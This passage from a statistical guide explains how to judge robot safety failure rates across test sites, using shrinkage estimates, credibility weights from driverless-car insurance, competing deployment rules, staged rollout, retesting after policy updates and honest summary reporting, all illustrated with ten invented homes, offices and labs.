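Shrunken rates make the sites look more alike than they are. The standard deviation of the ten log-odds is 0.70 before shrinkage and 0.54 after, and the estimate of τ, 0.63, lies between them. Evaluators should therefore use the fitted distribution to estimate how many buildings exceed some limit, instead of counting shrunken rates.

Shrinkage can also make a dangerous site look safer than it is when there is little data from it. Suppose an eleventh site has 5 failures in only 20 episodes. Its estimated failure rate shrinks from 25% to 14.1%, almost the same as Home 2's. But its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 26%, while Home 2's is probably between 10% and 19%.

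Whether Home 2 or the new site looks worse depends on the limit. Home 2 has a 97% chance of exceeding a limit of 10%, compared with 84% for the new site. For a limit of 20%, the chances are 1% for Home 2 and 15% for the new site. *Comment* (2008) likewise notes that when hospitals treat different numbers of patients, their ranking depends on those numbers and on the standard chosen.

A more serious problem arises when the sites with little data are dangerous as a group. *Mortality Rate Estimation and Standardization for Public Reporting* (George, Ročková and colleagues, 2015) found this problem in the model behind a US government website that compares hospitals' death rates after heart attacks. The model shrank every hospital's estimated death rate towards one national average, so small hospitals all came out close to average. It predicted that 23.1% of 1,302 later patients at the smallest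 fifth of hospitals would die, but 28.3% did. Among similar patients at the largest hospitals, 19.8% died. Letting the average depend on hospital size raised the prediction for the small hospitals to 28.4%.

Each small hospital had too few patients to reveal the error, but together they had enough. The same check on the ten sites gives an average shrunken rate of 9.3% for homes, compared with an observed 10.0%, and 3.3% for labs, compared with 2.5%. Shrinking every site's rate toward one common target makes homes look slightly too safe and labs slightly too dangerous.

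The error grows when a site has less data. A home with 2 failures in 20 episodes has a failure rate of 10%, which is typical for a home. Shrinking that rate towards the average of all ten sites gives 7.0%, while shrinking it towards the average of the other homes gives 9.9%. Evaluators should shrink each site's rate towards the average of other sites of the same type, although that average is uncertain with only three or four sites per type.

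### Credibility weights for driverless cars

Insurers call the weight on local data credibility. Jang's 2026 paper on pricing driverless-car liability in new operating areas uses the formula

Z = w / (w + K),

where w is the distance driven in a city and K is the ratio of the noise within cities to the variance between them. In Jang's data, K works out at about 56 million miles, the distance at which a city's own record and the general average count equally.

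| City | Million miles | Own crash rate | Weight (Z) | Blended rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 46.6 | 2.90 | 0.46 | 4.37 |
| San Francisco | 36.4 | 6.98 | 0.39 | 6.14 |
| Los Angeles | 25.7 | 7.23 | 0.32 | 6.11 |
| Austin | 7.3 | 10.15 | 0.12 | 6.12 |

Austin has the highest crash rate and the fewest miles, so blending changes its estimate the most. The estimate probably should be lower, because Austin's mileage was almost certainly underestimated, which inflated its rate. But if Austin's streets really are difficult enough to explain the high rate, an insurer using the blended rate would expect 40% fewer crashes than the city's record implies.

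These weights depend heavily on how the analyst measures noise. Jang measured it from the variation between quarters and software versions within each city. If crashes were independent, a city with N crashes would get a weight of Nτ²/(Nτ² + 1), where τ is the spread between cities. Jang's fitted τ is 0.38, which would give Austin, with 74 crashes, a weight of 0.91 instead of 0.12. The weights for the ten robot sites also assume independent episodes, so they are too high if failures cluster on particular days.

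Jang also tested whether a city's estimate should draw more on data from cities with similar roads and population. Each model predicted one city's results from the other three cities' data. Models that allowed for differences between cities did far better than a model with a single common rate, but using similarity brought no clear further improvement. Jang's simulations suggest that detecting such an improvement would take data from about twelve cities.

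### Four rules for deciding

Suppose the company wants failure rates of no more than 10%. It could apply that limit in at least four ways.

A limit on the average suits someone who cares about total harm, such as an insurer, because a failure counts the same wherever it happens. *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?* (2017) describes judging by expected cost in this way as risk-neutral. The ten sites pass easily, with an average of 6.0% and an interval of 3.0% to 9.0%. But this rule does not account for how the failures are spread between sites. *RoboLineage* (2026), a paper on a system for managing successive versions of a robot policy, warns that a high success rate may be unacceptable if the failures are concentrated in critical scenes.

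Whether a robot meets a limit on a total can also depend on how much it is tested. Kim's ROBOGATE approves a policy only if it meets five thresholds, including zero collisions. A robot that collides in 1% of episodes would meet that threshold 82% of the time in a test of 20 episodes, but only 13% of the time in a test of 200.

Limiting the chance that a new site's rate exceeds 10% protects the next customer, who doesn't benefit from low rates in other buildings. If the company accepts a chance of at most one in ten, the robot fails this rule, because the predicted chance is 17%. A safe robot can also fail if it was tested at too few sites, because the prediction is then too uncertain. That seems fair, since the company can fix it by testing at more sites.

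A limit on the worst tested site is easy to explain and needs no model. Home 2 fails it with a rate of 15.0%, and still fails after shrinkage. But the rule rewards companies for testing fewer sites. In the fitted distribution, about 14% of sites have true rates above 10%. A company that tests three sites has a 64% chance of finding none of them, compared with 22% for ten sites and 1% for thirty.

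The fourth rule requires a local trial before each deployment, so it doesn't assume that the new building resembles the old ones. For example, the company could allow at most 12 failures in 200 episodes, since a building with a true failure rate of 10% would pass only about 3% of the time. The labs, the offices and Home 1 would pass. Home 3 would not, because its 18 failures are too many to show that its true rate is below 10%.

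Local trials are expensive ($1,500 per building under the costs assumed earlier), and they reject many acceptable buildings. A home with a true failure rate of 8% would pass only 18% of the time. The robot's failures during a trial can also cause the harm the trial is meant to prevent. Stopping at the thirteenth failure would limit that harm. In a home like Home 2, it would end the trial after about 87 episodes and avoid most of the remaining failures.

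| Rule | Result for the ten sites | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Average at most 10% | 6.0% | Deploy everywhere |
| At most a 10% chance that a new site exceeds 10% | 17% | Don't deploy at new sites |
| No tested site above 10% | Home 2 at 15.0% | Don't deploy until it is fixed |
| At most 12 failures in a 200-episode local trial | Seven sites pass | Deploy at those seven |

The rules disagree less if the company applies them to each type of building separately. For labs and offices, the chance that a new site exceeds 10% is below 1%, so all four rules would allow deployment there. For homes the chance is 48%, which would rule out even a home like Home 1. The company could sensibly deploy in labs and offices based on the prediction and require a local trial in every home.

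California already requires a version of the local trial for driverless cars. California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires makers of ordinary cars to test for 50,000 miles throughout the intended operating domain (the roads and conditions the car is designed for). They must test for another 25,000 miles to change certain operating parameters later. Makers of heavy trucks may do up to 80% of their required miles in other states. Out-of-state miles therefore count fully up to a cap, which is a much cruder weighting than Jang's.

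The mileage alone proves little about rare harm. By the rule of three, 50,000 miles without an injury crash gives an upper bound of 60 injury crashes per million miles, while Waymo's benchmark for human drivers is 2.5 in Los Angeles and 6.7 in San Francisco. The state also requires a safety case, a documented argument that the vehicle is safe. According to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), the department can restrict a fleet's size, location, speed or weather conditions instead of banning it.

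### Reweighting to the planned fleet

The average passes its limit partly because six of the ten test sites are labs and offices. Suppose the company expects 90% of its robots to go to homes, 5% to offices and 5% to labs. With the same weighting by building type as before, the expected failure rate is

0.90 × 10.0% + 0.05 × 4.2% + 0.05 × 2.5% = 9.3%.

That is about 93,000 failures per million episodes instead of 60,000. The estimate is also less certain, because it depends almost entirely on four homes. Its 95% interval runs from roughly 4% to 15%, so the company can no longer be confident that the average is below 10%. The chance that a randomly chosen building in the fleet exceeds 10% rises from 17% to about 43%.

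The weights also have to match the question. George and colleagues distinguish the typical hospital from the hospital that treats the typical patient, who is more likely to be in a large one. The 9.3% is an average over buildings. If each lab and office used its robot ten times as often as each home, homes would account for 47% of episodes, and the rate per episode would be 6.5%. The company needs the per-episode rate to predict its total number of failures, but a regulator concerned about households should look at the rate for homes.

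### Staged deployment

A company can decide in stages by installing the robot in a few homes, adding their results to the data and recalculating before it continues. Suppose the robot fails in 24 of 200 episodes in the first new home, or 12%. The prediction interval for the next home's failure rate narrows from 1.9–38% to 4–24%. The chance that this rate exceeds 10% rises from 48% to about 55%, so the company should probably improve the robot before it expands.

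Homes that fail their trials must stay in the data. If the company removes the robot from them and analyses only the rest, each stage will make the robot look safer than it is.

A site's own results outweigh the forecast sooner when the forecast was less precise. Jang's median forecast for Miami was 0.68 crashes per million miles. After the first million miles, it would fall to 0.30 with no crashes or rise to 2.13 with three. Denver's forecast was narrower, with a median of 0.98, and the same results would move it only to 0.65 or 1.76. The starting medians were probably too low, but the pattern doesn't depend on that.

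The first stages of deployment will probably produce no serious injuries to count. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, calculate how much further operation a clean record can justify. They start with the probability that the system has no fault that could ever cause a mishap, and assume the worst about everything else. If that probability is 82%, a clean record gives 95% confidence that the system will complete the same amount of operation again without a mishap. At 92%, the same confidence extends to five times that amount.

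So if ten homes have run the robot for three months without an injury, the 82% figure would support another three months in ten homes, or six weeks in twenty. A growing fleet reaches the limit sooner. With a factor of five and a fixed fleet, one year without an injury supports five more years. If the company instead adds robots at a steady rate, total operation grows with the square of time, so one year without an injury supports only √6 − 1, or about 1.45, more years.

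The result depends on that starting probability, and 82% seems hard to justify for a learned policy in people's homes. Bishop and colleagues don't expect much confidence of this kind for cars on public roads either. Their calculation also assumes the conditions of use stay the same.

*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) estimates how much an old record is worth when conditions change. In its example, a car moves from winter to summer driving in the same city, and the assessor is 90% sure that summer is no more dangerous. In that case, 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure replace only about 120 summer ones. Nobody could reasonably claim that conditions are no worse for a robot moving from labs to homes, so its lab record should count for even less.

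### Testing again after an update

A policy update raises the same problem, because it changes the robot at every site at once. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues treat software updates as a change of context but leave them for future work. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) extends a similar method to new vehicle versions as well as new environments. Both approaches rely on prior knowledge of how the failure rate before a change relates to the rate after it, and that knowledge may be weak for a retrained robot policy.

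The policy trained mostly on home recordings, for example, reduced total failures by a quarter but doubled them in labs. A company that repeated its tests only in homes would have seen a large improvement and sent the update to everyone. A company should instead repeat the tests at some sites of every type and keep the old version ready to restore. Detecting a rise from 2.5% to 5% in labs with 80% power takes about 900 episodes under each policy, so a small retest will detect only large changes.

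Regulators can require retesting too. *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026), a summary by the law firm Covington, says driverless-car makers need a permit modification for any of seven kinds of change, including changes to the level of automation or the days of operation. Each modification brings more test miles and safety-case work.

### A model report

Kress-Gazit and colleagues complain that robotics papers often give a success rate with little or no information about the number of runs, the starting conditions or the criteria for success. They recommend a rubric that, among other things, records collisions separately. In their pancake-flipping test, one policy succeeded in 4 of 23 attempts with no unexpected collisions, while another succeeded in 11 of 17 with two collisions.

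A report on the ten invented sites could begin with the following table and plot. Each circle is a site's observed rate, with a line showing its 95% confidence interval. The line at the bottom is the prediction interval for a new site.

```
          Failures  0%        5%        10%       15%       20%
Lab 1      4/200      --o------
Lab 2      6/200       ---o-------
Lab 3      5/200      ---o------
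Office 1   8/200        ----o-------
Office 2  10/200         -----o--------
Office 3   7/200       ----o-------
Home 1    12/200           -----o--------
Home 2    30/200                         ---------o-----------
Home 3    18/200                ------o----------
Home 4    20/200                 -------o----------
New site              =========o===============================
```

The rest fits in a second table, with invented details where the example has not yet supplied them.

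| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Policy | One version, unchanged throughout |
| Scoring | Two people at a central office scored every episode from video |
| Spread between sites | τ = 0.63 on the log-odds scale (95% interval 0.35 to 1.22) |
| Prediction for a new site of unknown type | 1.2% to 21% |
| Prediction for a new home | 1.9% to 38%, from four homes |
| Planned fleet (90% homes) | 9.3%, with an interval of roughly 4% to 15% |
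| Choice of sites | Volunteers known to the team, three or four of each type |
| Exclusions | Three episodes at Office 2 during a power cut, which the team reran the next day |
| Where the result applies | Labs, offices and homes like these, with this version of the policy and cameras mounted by the team's engineers |

A full report would also define what counts as a safety failure, give the task completion rate at each site and describe the worst failures.

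Most readers will see only a summary, and a summary can mislead even if every number in it is correct:

> In 2,000 test episodes across labs, offices and homes, the robot had a safety failure rate of 6.0% (95% confidence interval 5.0% to 7.0%).

A family would reasonably conclude that the rate in their home will be about 6%. A better summary is only a little longer:

The robot had safety failures in 2–3% of episodes in three labs, 3.5–5% in three offices and 6–15% in four homes. The sites were volunteered. With data from only four homes, the rate in another home could be anywhere from 2% to 38%.
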